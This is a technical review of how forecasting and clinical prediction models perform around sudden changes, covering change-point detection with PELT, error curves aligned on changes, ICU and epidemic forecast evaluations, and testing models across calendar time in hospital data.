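A penalty of 200 detects the 20 mmHg drop and ignores the stray reading, but it misses the lasting 5 mmHg drop. A penalty of 100 detects the 5 mmHg drop but also treats the stray reading as a one-minute regime. Killick and colleagues list two standard penalties. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mmHg and each change point adds one parameter, the new mean, these come to 50 (Akaike's criterion) and 75 (the Bayesian criterion) in this example. Both would mark the stray reading as a regime, because they assume normally distributed noise, in which a 20 mmHg outlier is very rare. Setting a minimum segment length avoids this.

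PELT finds the exact minimum by working through the series once. Let F(s) be the lowest total cost for the first s readings and C the cost of a segment. Then

F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + C(readings t+1 to s) + β]

where t is the last reading before the current segment and F(0) = −β, so the first segment carries no penalty. Checking every t for every s takes time proportional to the square of the series length. PELT saves time by discarding a candidate t for good once F(t) + C(readings t+1 to s) is at least F(s), because a segment starting after s will from then on do at least as well. (This version of the rule holds for squared deviations. Other costs may need an added constant.) In the first row of the table, with a penalty of 200, the second reading of 60 is enough to discard every starting point before 10:00. Grantham and colleagues note that this pruning often shortens the running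 time dramatically. If change points keep occurring at a steady rate as the series grows, the expected time is proportional to its length.

No penalty is right for every purpose, so it is sensible to repeat the evaluation with several. Truong and colleagues describe an extension of PELT that covers a range of penalties, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) is about searching such a range efficiently. In Tae and colleagues' data, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 gave 26.75, 9.09 and 6.00 change points per recording. The choice of cost function had an even larger effect. Replacing their kernel cost, which can respond to changes in the whole distribution, with squared deviations raised the count from 9.09 to 121.70. They chose the settings that gave the largest average change in pressure between segments, which favours large changes.

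Labels made in hindsight can depend on later readings. Suppose that a stray 60 arrives at 10:00 after ten readings of 80. With a penalty of 200, PELT at first marks a change, because keeping the reading in the old segment would add 364 to the squared error. When the next reading is 80 again, the best segmentation has no change point. Staff at the bedside don't yet have the later readings, so an error curve shows how badly a model does near a change but doesn't help them tell when one is near.

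### Aligning the forecasts

The evaluator next sets the time of every labelled change to zero and groups the forecasts by the distance from their origin to the change. Each step of the horizon needs its own error curve, because averaging over the steps blurs sharp jumps into a gradual rise. In the running example, the error in the first forecast minute jumps at the 10:00 origin, and the error in the sixth jumps at the 9:55 origin.

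Averaging over the horizon can also change which model looks best. Lin and colleagues ranked 24 forecasting methods by how much their performance dropped when the simulated data became harder to forecast. The rankings for steps 1 to 24 and steps 97 to 192 had a correlation of only 0.624, and two methods moved by ten or more places.

Errors in the labels also blur the curve. Suppose the labels are wrong by up to two minutes in either direction, with each error equally likely. For one-minute forecasts from the 12-reading mean, the peak then falls from 20 mmHg to about 17, and the forecast error seems to start rising two minutes before the change, although it is actually zero until the change. A small early rise in a real curve is therefore weak evidence that anything was happening in the patient beforehand.

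When two changes occur close together, the period after the first overlaps the period before the second. Excluding such pairs keeps this overlap from distorting the error curve, but it also excludes some of the least stable patients.

### Stable periods and uncertainty

Patients who have a collapse are often harder to forecast even when they are stable. Suppose their error is 6 mmHg in stable periods and 10 mmHg near a change, while the average stable error across all patients is 4 mmHg. Compared with the all-patient average, their error appears to rise by 6 mmHg near a change, but it rises by only 4 mmHg from their own stable error. The baseline should therefore be the same patients' error at the same step of the horizon, from forecast origins far from any change.

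Readings from one patient resemble each other, so 400 of them contain much less information than one reading from each of 400 patients. A bootstrap that resamples whole patients accounts for this. The evaluator draws patients at random with replacement until the sample is as big as the original, recomputes the curve, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results at each distance gives the interval. Lin and colleagues apply the same principle to simulations by averaging all the forecasts from each random seed, then treating the ten seeds as ten observations.

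Error curves are also easy to over-interpret. Lin and colleagues picked five patterns that looked convincing in their first batch of simulations, specified the direction and test for each, and then ran three new batches of ten seeds. Only one pattern held up in all three.

### Adding up the error around a switch

A full curve is hard to compare across many models, so *L-Drive*, the 2026 paper on forecasting models that lag behind changes, reduces it to two numbers. *L-Drive* first finds the events by taking the difference between each reading and the previous one, combining the differences across all variables, and keeping the times in the top 10%, with a minimum gap between them. TailAUC is the sum of the absolute errors in a fixed window after an event. ExcessAUC adds up only the part of each error above the model's steady-state level, which is its mean absolute error away from events:

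TailAUC = sum over the window of |error|

ExcessAUC = sum over the window of max(0, |error| − steady-state error)

For example, suppose a model's steady-state error is 4 mmHg and its errors in the five minutes after a drop are 20, 15, 9, 5 and 3. TailAUC is 52, and ExcessAUC is 16 + 11 + 5 + 1 + 0 = 33.

The two measures can rank models differently. On a solar power dataset, iTransformer had a higher TailAUC than TimeBridge (29.00 against 23.29) but a slightly lower ExcessAUC (15.66 against 15.96). A model with large errors everywhere has a high steady-state level, which makes its excess look small, so an evaluation should report both measures.

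ExcessAUC is also above zero when no change has occurred, because it counts errors above the steady-state level and ignores those below it. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, each calm minute adds about 1.2 mmHg on average, or 18 mmHg over a 15-minute window. Subtracting the average ExcessAUC of randomly chosen calm windows would correct this.

For patient monitoring, the definition of an event is probably the biggest weakness. Taking the top 10% of differences will include stray readings, miss slow falls, and mark events even in a patient who is stable all day. The window also starts at the event, so neither number includes the error of forecasts made before the change for times after it. The paper's datasets cover electricity, solar power and weather.

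### A test on blood pressure estimates

Tae and colleagues applied change-point labels to clinical data. Their models use the signal from a photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor, which shines light into the skin and records how the blood volume changes with each heartbeat. A model takes ten seconds of this signal and estimates the blood pressure during the same ten seconds, rather than forecasting it. The task therefore lacks the two main causes of error in the running example, a horizon that reaches across a change and a long look-back window full of old readings.

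The recordings come from PulseDB, a public dataset that combines intensive-care and surgical patients whose true blood pressure was measured in an artery. The test set has 279 patients and 111,600 ten-second segments. PELT divided each recording into regimes, and a regime counted as unstable if it had a systolic pressure above 180 mmHg or a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. About 12% of the test segments were unstable. The table gives the mean absolute error for systolic pressure, in mmHg, for four models and for a baseline that always predicts the median of the training data.

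| Model | Whole recordings | Unstable intervals | Rise | Error as a share of the constant guess's error, whole → unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 16.48 | 21.10 | 4.62 | 100% → 100% |
| Inception1D | 13.79 | 17.04 | 3.25 | 84% → 81% |
| PaPaGei-S | 13.68 | 15.81 | 2.13 | 83% → 75% |
| Pulse-PPG | 13.72 | 17.84 | 4.12 | 83% → 85% |
| AnyPPG | 14.79 | 17.40 | 2.61 | 90% → 82% |

All four models did worse in unstable intervals, by about 2 to 4 mmHg. Errors in diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats, rose by about 0.5 to 1.6 mmHg. The study concludes that averages over whole recordings hide failures at clinically important moments. (It also tests balanced training, re-calibration and an online detector, which belong with methods of correction.)

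Error rose in unstable intervals, but it is doubtful how much of the rise was due to change. The constant guess's error rose more than any model's. It rose because the definition of "unstable" selects extreme pressures, which lie far from the median. Most models shrink their estimates towards typical values when the signal is ambiguous, so they too will have larger errors at the extremes, even in a patient whose pressure has been steady for hours. Relative to the constant guess, three of the four models did better in unstable intervals than overall.

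The labels also do not measure distance from a change. An entire regime at a mean pressure of 60 mmHg counts as unstable, including its last minute, while a sudden rise in systolic pressure from 100 to 140 mmHg does not count. In the surgical data, 85.4% of unstable segments occurred while the patient was on a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers take this as a sign that PELT finds changes caused by drugs. But they give no figure for stable segments, and the 65 mmHg threshold would select these patients anyway, because doctors give vasopressors to patients with low pressure.

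Matching segments by true pressure would separate the effect of a recent change from the effect of extreme pressures. For each segment in the first few minutes after a change, the evaluator finds another with nearly the same true pressure that is far from any change, from the same patient if possible. If the errors are equal, the rise in error after a change comes from extreme pressures. If the error is larger just after the change, the change itself matters, perhaps because a drug has altered the blood vessels and therefore the relation between pulse shape and pressure. Comparing extreme with ordinary pressures, both far from a change, would measure the effect of extreme pressures alone.

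The reported uncertainty is too small to show which differences in error are real. The 95% interval for Inception1D over whole recordings is 13.79 ± 0.03 mmHg. With 279 patients, an interval that narrow would require their average errors to have a standard deviation of only about 0.26 mmHg, so it was almost certainly calculated as if segments were independent. If that standard deviation is actually 6 mmHg, the interval is about ±0.7 mmHg. The difference between 13.68 and 13.79 could then easily be due to chance, although a rise of 3 mmHg in the same patients might well be too large for chance to explain.

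### Missing readings around transitions

To keep only clean signals, PulseDB drops segments with incomplete heartbeats and segments where the correlation between the light signal and arterial pressure is below 0.9. The test set has about 49 minutes of signal per recording, but calibrating every two hours gave an average of 3.3 calibrations per recording, so the recordings must span several hours, most of which are missing from the data.

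The gaps are unlikely to be random. A collapsing patient often has a weak pulse, and staff may be moving the patient or flushing the arterial line, so the filter could remove the segments in which a model would do worst. The measured rise in error would then be too small. Gaps also distort distance, because the fifth segment after a change may come 50 seconds or two hours later. The remedy is to measure distance in clock time and plot the share of missing readings at each distance beside the error.

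### Scoring only the cases with a change

Scoring only the minutes in which a drop happens makes even a good forecast look poor, as in the earlier example of a 1% chance of a drop. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and noise with twice that part's variance. The ideal forecast, which equals the predictable part, has a mean absolute error of 0.64 over all cases and 1.35 over the largest 5% of outcomes. A forecast that adds 2.5 to the ideal one has an error of 2.51 overall but 1.16 on the largest 5%, so it scores better than the ideal forecast on those outcomes. Similarly, a model that always forecasts 60 mmHg would look accurate in the minutes after every drop.

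*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who are judged only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the risk, because nobody checks their false alarms. A developer who tunes a model only on errors near change points has the same incentive.

Grouping forecasts made before a change by their distance from it selects them by outcome. The comparison is fairer after the change because the model's data then include the drop, but hindsight labels still keep it from being perfectly fair. For example, some patients recover within a minute of the first reading of 60. PELT with a high penalty leaves these patients out, so a model that sensibly allowed for recovery appears slow to respond.

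Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by the forecast avoids the bias. One could likewise group origins by something known at the time, such as a drug injection in the last five minutes, and include the patients whose pressure then held steady. One could also score every case with a measure that gives extremes more weight. Lerch and colleagues discuss such scores for probability forecasts, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops them for single-value forecasts. At a minimum, a study should report the error over all origins next to the curve, so that a model that always predicts deterioration does not look accurate.

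### Simulated change points

Real recordings may contain too few changes for a reliable curve, and the true times of those changes are unknown. Simulation solves both problems if the simulated changes resemble real ones.

Toye, Gomez and Kleinberg (2024), in *Simulation of Health Time Series with Nonstationarity*, learned the changes from data. They ran a change detection algorithm on real glucose sensor readings from people with type 1 diabetes, trained a classifier to predict when a change occurs, and fitted distributions to the changes' durations and sizes. They then added changes drawn from these models to a standard glucose simulator's output. The table gives the root mean squared error, in mg/dL, of two forecasting methods on data simulated to match a set of 12 patients.

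| Data | Linear regression | LSTM (a recurrent neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 3.27 | 10.09 |
| Simulator with random shifts in mean and variability | 15.13 | 14.16 |
| Simulator with learned changes | 22.03 | 22.94 |
| Real patients | 24.56 | 23.48 |

On the plain simulator, linear regression looked about seven times as accurate as it really is. Adding the learned changes removed most of this discrepancy, but their realistic timing may not be the reason. The random shifts were mostly below about 10 mg/dL, while the learned changes in the mean clustered around +39 and −36 mg/dL, so size alone could explain much of the difference. The classifier was also weak at exact timing, with an AUROC of 0.62, or 0.77 when predictions within 30 minutes counted as correct. A similar average error does not guarantee a similar error curve around each change, and the real data have no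 true change times to check against.

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) insert changes into real energy and weather series. In one of their tests, the trend, daily cycle and noise in the model's input switch to a new pattern, and blocks of readings go missing, mostly around the switch. This clustering of gaps is worth copying because hospital data probably have it too. But the correct forecast is still the original future, as if the change had never happened. In the running example, this would be a slipped sensor that shows 60 while the patient's pressure is still 80.

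Models that ignore the change therefore score better on this test. An LSTM's error rose by a median of 9%, while the error of TimesFM, a large pretrained model, rose by about 87,000%. A model that adapts quickly to a real collapse would probably fail this test, so a good score is not evidence of fast adaptation.

A test of adaptation also has to change the target. One could take a stable stretch from a real patient, subtract 20 mmHg from every reading after a chosen minute, in both the input and the future, and run the model on the original and altered versions. Because the change time is exact and the same patient serves as the control, the difference in error at each distance is the effect of the drop. Lin and colleagues pair their simulated series in a similar way, changing one parameter and keeping the random seed fixed. But a real collapse also alters heart rate, breathing and treatment,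 so a model that uses those signals would detect the artificial drop less readily than a real one.

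## How much error rises in patient monitoring and epidemic forecasting

Few evaluations on real data plot error against distance from a change. Most compare calm periods with volatile ones, which may also differ in their patients, the size of the values being forecast and the quality of the records. Forecasts did worse in volatile periods in every field covered here, but by very different amounts. In intensive care, errors in vital-sign forecasts were about 5% larger in the day before a serious event. In epidemics, prediction intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes sometimes contained fewer than half.

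### Vital signs in intensive care

Nie and colleagues tested their six-hour forecasts on 1,029 patients excluded from training. They divided each error by the typical spread of that vital sign so they could average across vital signs. The average error rose 20%, from 0.338 for the first hour ahead to 0.405 for the sixth. Over all six hours, the error averaged 7.7 mmHg for mean arterial pressure and 6.6 beats a minute for heart rate.

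Error grows with the horizon even in a stable patient, so these figures are not evidence of how sudden changes affect it. To examine these changes, the researchers plotted the forecast whose error was the median, a choice they had fixed in advance. The forecast followed the patient's blood pressure while it was steady but fell back towards the average during abrupt swings. Because this was a typical case, the problem is probably common, but one plot cannot show how large it is.

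Two measures over the whole test set are consistent with the plot. The model predicted the direction of change correctly 45.2% of the time. Repeating the last reading, which always forecasts no change, scored 11.8%, so presumably about 12% of the changes were zero. Guessing "up" or "down" at random would then score about 44%. The model also misplaced the peak of the six-hour curve by an average of 1.8 hours, close to the 1.9-hour average gap between two hours picked at random from the six.

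All 12 trained models in the comparison predicted the direction correctly between 44.5% and 45.3% of the time, although their designs differ widely. This suggests that the inputs limit accuracy. The dataset had no reliable record of treatments over time, so no model could account for a drug that had just been given and would change the pressure.

The study also roughly measures distance to an event labelled in the dataset, by grouping the forecasts made in the 24 hours before it. The event is probably sepsis, but there are no infection records to confirm this. These forecasts had an average error of about 0.395, compared with 0.376 for patients without the event. That 5% difference is smaller than the 7% increase in error from the first to the second hour ahead.

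Averaging error over a single 24-hour group could easily hide a sharp peak. If one forecast in 20 spans a sudden change and has twice the usual error, the group's average rises by only 5%. The data are also hourly medians, so a dip in blood pressure that affects fewer than half of an hour's readings doesn't appear in the data used for forecasting or evaluation.

However, the two groups had different mixes of patients. Only 13% of the patients with the event were in the cardiovascular unit, compared with 36% of the others, and errors were higher in the trauma, medical and surgical units. Some of the 5% may therefore be due to the type of patient rather than the approaching event.

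In glucose forecasting, the simulation by Toye and colleagues avoids the problem of comparing different patients, because the same simulator produced the series with and without changes. They found a large rise in error, but they averaged it over whole series, so the result does not show how long the rise lasts after each change.

### Daily organ-failure scores

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Albouq and Aslam (2026), in *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a neural network to forecast an intensive-care patient's next-day total from three days of data. On 4,914 test sequences, the network's mean absolute error was 1.46 points, slightly worse than the 1.40 from repeating the current day's score. The network's root mean squared error,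 which gives more weight to large misses, was slightly better, at 1.91 against 1.93.

The evidence about volatility comes from plots of six sampled stays. The network tracked stable and slowly changing patients closely, but did worse as changes became faster and larger. In the most volatile stay, the score swung between about 8 and 16 over roughly 28 days, and the forecasts fell 2 to 3 points short of the peaks. In another stay, the score dropped to about 4 and recovered to about 9, while the forecasts stayed between 5 and 6. The plots compare calm and volatile patients, but do not measure error by distance from a change.

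Forecasts would fall short of the peaks even without any change point. The network explained 71.5% of the variance in the scores, so if its forecasts were well calibrated and linearly related to the actual scores, they would on average lie only 71.5% as far from the mean. The average score in this very ill group was about 11, so on days when the actual score was 16, such forecasts would average about 14.6, which is 1.4 points too low. The network's forecasts were also about 0.4 points too low overall. Together these come to 1.8 points, not far below the observed 2 to 3, so most of the shortfall may come from looking only at the highest scores.

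The score rose by at least two points, which counts as deterioration, in 733 of the test sequences. The network forecast such a rise in only 19 of them and raised 34 false alarms. The misses are partly a result of hedging. If a patient has a 30% chance of a four-point rise and a 70% chance of no change, the hedged forecast is a rise of 1.2 points, which does not count as an alarm. The forecast would reach two points only if the chance of the four-point rise reached 50%. When Albouq and Aslam used the size of the forecast change as a risk score instead, its AUROC was 0.663, so the forecasts do contain some warning of deterioration.

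The network also gave almost all the weight to the most recent day and nearly ignored the two before it. Albouq and Aslam attribute this to the strong resemblance between one day's score and the next, which means that using the earlier days does little to reduce error in training. A model that ignores the direction in which scores are moving will be late to predict each change in that direction.

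Missing data probably affect the result too. The study kept only days with measurements of all six components, but doctors order some of the laboratory tests only one to three times a week, so the remaining patients are the most closely monitored and the sickest. Patients whose condition changes quickly are less likely to have three complete days in a row, so the test set may leave out some of the hardest cases.

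### Covid-19 cases in the United States

Epidemic forecasts provide a much larger record. From 2020, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies. Its organisers combined them into an ensemble by taking their median at each probability level. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. The forecasts covered places ranging from single counties to the whole country.

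During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week forecasts for the states. In the last case forecasts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted, in December 2021, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

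To compare phases, the researchers estimated the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. They used it to label each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or trough. They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which rises when prediction intervals are wider or outcomes fall outside them, so lower is better. They compared the forecasts with a baseline model that projects the latest week's count forward, with a range based on the sizes of past changes.

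Most models scored worst in weeks when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling. They generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during falls. The baseline wrongly forecast no change in these weeks, but it still beat most teams because its intervals were wider. The teams' main fault was therefore overconfidence. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes overall at any geographical scale, so the overconfidence was not limited to these weeks.

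Two models beat the baseline in all four phases: the Hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, a mixture of three machine-learning models. LNQ-ens1 had close to the intended coverage throughout, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, two of the three waves in which the other forecasts failed.

### Growth phases and turning points

If cases grow by 50% a week for two months, the whole increasing phase is one regime, and the change point is the week in which that growth began. Poor forecasts throughout the phase could mean that models adapt slowly, or that fast growth is hard to forecast at any distance from a change. Lopez and colleagues compare phases, so their main results cannot separate these explanations.

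Their analysis of forecast direction gives some evidence that the forecasts adapted slowly. They counted a forecast as "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance of a rise from the latest count. These forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, followed by weeks of growth. Teams also often forecast a decline for weeks in which cases had already reached their lowest point. Like the 12-reading mean after the fall in blood pressure, these forecasts continued the old regime after it had ended.

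The scores were better in peak weeks than in weeks of growth or decline, partly because a missed turning point adds little error at first. Suppose that cases have been rising by 20% a week and stand at 100. A forecast that extends the rise predicts 120 for the next week, which is 20% too high if cases stay at 100 and 50% too high if they fall to 80. Most of the error caused by missing the peak therefore appears in the decline.

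In January 2021 the national ensemble forecasts missed a large fall in cases, and in December 2021 they missed a large rise. In both periods, only the one-week forecasts had 95% intervals that contained the reported numbers.

### Influenza admissions in the United States

The CDC runs a similar project for influenza, FluSight. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for the country, the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. The table gives the share of reported weekly counts, across the states and territories, that fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals.

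| Season | Weeks ahead | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22 | 4 | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 1 | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 4 | 78% | 15% |

The 2022–23 season started unusually early. Admissions rose sharply through October and November and peaked at 26,600 a week in early December. One-week forecasts performed worst in late November, when admissions were rising fastest. Only one model, which relied on human judgement, kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It did not submit enough forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation, so its coverage may have been luck.

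Picking out the worst week in hindsight exaggerates the problem, because an epidemic tends to surprise forecasters in many states at once. If all states moved together, a perfectly calibrated forecast would have zero coverage in one week out of 20 and 100% in the rest. A season of about 30 weeks would then have one or two weeks with zero coverage even if the model had no fault. But in 2022–23 the ensemble's one-week coverage was below 90% in about a third of the weeks and averaged 86%, so its intervals were too narrow.

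This study also compares periods and does not measure distance from a change point. It identifies the weeks of poor forecasts by date, and the researchers link those weeks to rapid change by comparing them with the admissions curve.

### Large numbers, poor data and few waves

Errors in case counts grow with the counts themselves. Suppose that cases grow by 50% a week and a model always assumes 40%. Its one-week forecast is always about 7% too low, which is a miss of 100 cases when the true number is 1,500 and 1,000 cases when it is 15,000, although neither the growth rate nor the model has changed. Any score in units of cases will therefore look bad late in a wave.

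Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the number of reported cases in their regression, and the difference between phases remained. Mathis and colleagues repeated their scoring on the logarithms of the counts, which turns absolute errors into relative ones, and the same five models scored best in both seasons. Whether a number falls inside an interval does not depend on the units, so large counts do not explain the sharp drop in coverage.

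Reporting problems are a more serious rival explanation, because testing and record-keeping come under strain just when cases surge. Lopez and colleagues checked this by leaving out the weeks whose counts health departments later revised, and their results hardly changed. They also left out the weeks with outlying daily counts, about 3% of the total, together with the week after each, and found similar results. For influenza, 94% of revisions in 2021–22 and 83% in 2022–23 changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions. These checks would miss a gradual change that no one noticed or corrected, such as more people testing at home and never appearing in the counts.

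Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases in Australia's eight states and territories, made from July 2020 to December 2022 for up to 28 days ahead. The ensemble consistently beat the four teams' individual models, and performance was lowest during rapid changes, such as around epidemic peaks. The share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from 82% in 2020 to 48% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, so the forecasters had to estimate more of these dates as the large waves arrived.

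The Australian consortium tried to limit forecasting error by reviewing every model each week and leaving out forecasts that reacted too strongly to the latest counts, which reporting delays made unreliable. This precaution is sensible, but it slows the response to a real change because the latest counts are also the first evidence that a new regime has begun.

The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence. County forecasts make up 97% of the 9.7 million in Lopez and colleagues' evaluation, and cases in neighbouring counties usually rise and fall together. The finding about growth phases is based on three national waves, each with its own causes, including new variants, the season and changes in behaviour. The agreement between two diseases and two countries is therefore more convincing than millions of forecasts for one disease in one country.

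### Deaths as a contrast with cases

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 models that forecast weekly deaths at 55 US locations over 79 weeks. The ensemble was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. Lopez and colleagues note that death forecasts were generally better than case forecasts, with most teams beating the baseline and the ensemble achieving higher coverage.

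A likely reason is that deaths have a clearer early signal than cases do. People usually test positive some time before they die, so cases rise before deaths, and 24 of the 28 models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation used case counts as an input. Lopez and colleagues found no equally clear signal for case forecasts in traditional public health data.

Despite this advantage, forecasts of Covid-19 deaths were also too low during increases and too high during decreases, according to Mathis and colleagues.

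### Event risk at different warning times

By contrast, models that predict the risk of an event should improve as the event approaches, if there are warning signs. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actionwave*, as part of a benchmark of 20 prediction tasks from intensive care, surgery and emergency departments. The models use waveforms from bedside monitors, such as arterial pressure or the heart's electrical activity. The researchers varied the gap between the forecast origin and the period in which the event may occur.

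The table gives the AUROC for three of the surgical tasks and the average over all seven forecasting tasks. "Low blood pressure" is hypotension during the operation. "Accelerating fall" is a steepening drop in mean arterial pressure. "Coupled response" is a joint reaction of the circulation, which the researchers link to surgical stimulation.

| Gap (minutes) | Low blood pressure | Accelerating fall | Coupled response | Average of seven tasks |
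|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 0.552 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 15 | 0.682 | 0.551 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| 30 | 0.660 | 0.548 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| 45 | 0.653 | 0.559 | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| 60 | 0.611 | 0.535 | 0.743 | 0.624 |
| 75 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.750 | 0.632 |

The AUROC for predicting low blood pressure is highest five minutes ahead, and more than half of its total decline at longer lead times occurs by 15 minutes. Much of the warning therefore appears in the last 15 minutes, as one would expect for an event defined by a threshold.

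The accelerating fall is the closest of these tasks to a change point because it is a change in the slope of the pressure. Its AUROC stayed between 0.535 and 0.567 at every gap, only a little better than chance, and predicting the fall five minutes ahead was no easier than predicting it 75 minutes ahead. The waveforms apparently contain few signs that a fall is about to steepen.

The rise in the last column and the jump in the coupled response at 60 minutes do not show that long-range prediction is better, because moving the outcome period later also changes which cases count. An operation must last long enough for the outcome to be known, and patients who already have the event may drop out. Peng and colleagues kept each patient in the same training or test group at every gap, but the mix of eligible moments and the frequency of the event could still change. They suggest that the jump reflects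 changes in surgical stimulation during an operation.

Warning time had less effect outside the operating theatre. For predicting sepsis in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.629 two hours ahead, 0.619 at four hours and 0.629 at six, and these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. In the emergency department, the AUROC for predicting failing heart or lung function fell only from 0.647 with no gap to 0.626 with a 30-minute gap.

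Of the studies here, Actionwave comes closest to measuring performance by distance from the event, although only before it and only for risk scores. It also avoids the selection effect of scoring only the cases with a change, because each test includes the patients who did not have the event. Nie and colleagues' 24-hour group contains only patients who went on to have one.

### Comparing the fields

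In every field, forecasts of values are too low when the series rises and too high when it falls. This happens partly because old data in the look-back window make forecasts late, and partly because hedging keeps them short of extreme values at any distance from a change. Faster adaptation would help only with the lateness.

The evidence that forecasts lag behind changes is strongest for Covid-19, where predictions of a rise were most common at the peak. In patient monitoring, cautious predictions and extreme values explain more of the results. Most of the shortfall at the SOFA peaks could arise without any change. The blood pressure estimates that Tae and colleagues tested were worse in unstable intervals partly because the definition of "unstable" selected extreme pressures.

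Existing data could further separate the mechanisms. The Forecast Hub keeps its old forecasts, and the reproduction number gives an approximate date for each turning point in each state. An evaluator could plot relative error and coverage by the number of weeks from the date when the reproduction number crossed 1, and resample whole waves to estimate the uncertainty. If models react late to turning points, the error should fall as growth continues at a steady rate. If fast growth is hard to forecast, the error should stay high until the growth ends.

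## How prediction models lose accuracy when hospitals change

An evaluator can measure the effect of a hospital-level change by tracking a model's accuracy from year to year, but few developers have done this. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning for health and found that none had taken time into account. One obstacle is that publishers of medical datasets usually remove the dates to protect patients.

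### Testing across calendar time

Developers normally pool patients from all years, train on a random majority and test on the rest. Suppose a hospital has ten years of data and replaced its record system at the start of year 7. A random split puts patients from both systems in the training set, so the model learns what the new records look like before it is tested on them. A model in use at the start of year 7 could have been trained only on records from the old system.

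Zhou and colleagues' procedure, EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time), instead repeats what a developer could have done at each date:

1. Choose a date on which the hospital might have put a model into use.
2. Train the model only on patients from that date or earlier.
3. Test it on held-out patients from the latest training period, then separately on all patients from each later period.
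4. Move the date forward by one period and start again.

For a model that goes into use in year 6 of 10, the data divide as follows.

| Use of the data | Four-year window | All past data |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Years 3–6 | Years 1–6 |
| Test on current patients | Held-out patients from year 6 | Held-out patients from year 6 |
| Tests on future patients | Years 7, 8, 9 and 10, each separately | Years 7, 8, 9 and 10, each separately |

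If the earliest start is year 4, this gives seven models and 28 scores for each choice of training data, compared with one score from a random split. The extra scores help to distinguish an abrupt change from gradual ageing. In the record-system example, the models from years 4, 5 and 6 would all lose accuracy in year 7, when they are three, two and one years old. If the models were ageing gradually instead, each would lose accuracy at about the same age, and so in a different calendar year.

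Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to six sources of data, including cancer registries, Covid-19 cases, intensive-care records and chest X-rays. In most periods, the model trained on the random split scored higher than any model a hospital could have had by then. Part of this gap may come from the random split's larger training set, which covers the whole study period, so the gap does not measure distribution shift alone.

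The best model also depended on how the researchers tested. On the random split, a small neural network had the best or joint-best AUROC for five-year survival in all three cancers in the registry data. When the researchers tested across time, logistic regression, a much simpler method, overtook it once the models were 30 years old for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer.

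EMDOT's splits are still unrealistic in one way, because they leave no gap for outcomes to occur. A doctor learns whether a patient has survived five years only when the five years are over, so a cancer model treated as going into use in 2000 is trained on outcomes that nobody would have had until 2005. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in part of *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, a study of heart disease and stroke. They trained on patients who entered before 2000, left five years for the outcomes to occur, and tested on patients who entered in 2005.

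### Abrupt steps

The best-known sudden loss of accuracy occurred in 2008, when the Boston hospital whose intensive-care records make up the public MIMIC databases replaced its electronic record system. The AUROC of models that predicted death fell suddenly. Nestor and colleagues reported this in 2019, and Zhou and colleagues summarise the result. Training on the full history, with inputs that experts had grouped into clinical concepts, prevented most of the drop.

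Grouping probably helped because the two systems filed the same measurement under different item numbers. Heart rate, for example, is item 211 in one and item 220045 in the other. If a model treats each number as a separate input, the heart rate input it relied on is empty after the switch. Grouping both numbers into a single heart rate input prevents this.

The cancer registries had similar abrupt changes. In 1988 they introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and the AUROC of newly trained lung cancer models jumped. The codes disappeared in 2003, and models trained on only the most recent four years of data lost much of their accuracy. Models trained on all the data since 1975 avoided this drop, even when Zhou and colleagues cut the training sets to the same size. These models had also learned from patients diagnosed before the codes existed, so they could make predictions without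 them.

On the national Covid-19 data, however, the four-month window did better than the full history at every model age. Covid-19 changed quickly, so recent data were more relevant, and the dataset was so large that four months still provided plenty of data. The trade-off is similar to the one between the 4-reading and 12-reading windows in the blood pressure example, except that old hospital data can become relevant again when an earlier situation returns.

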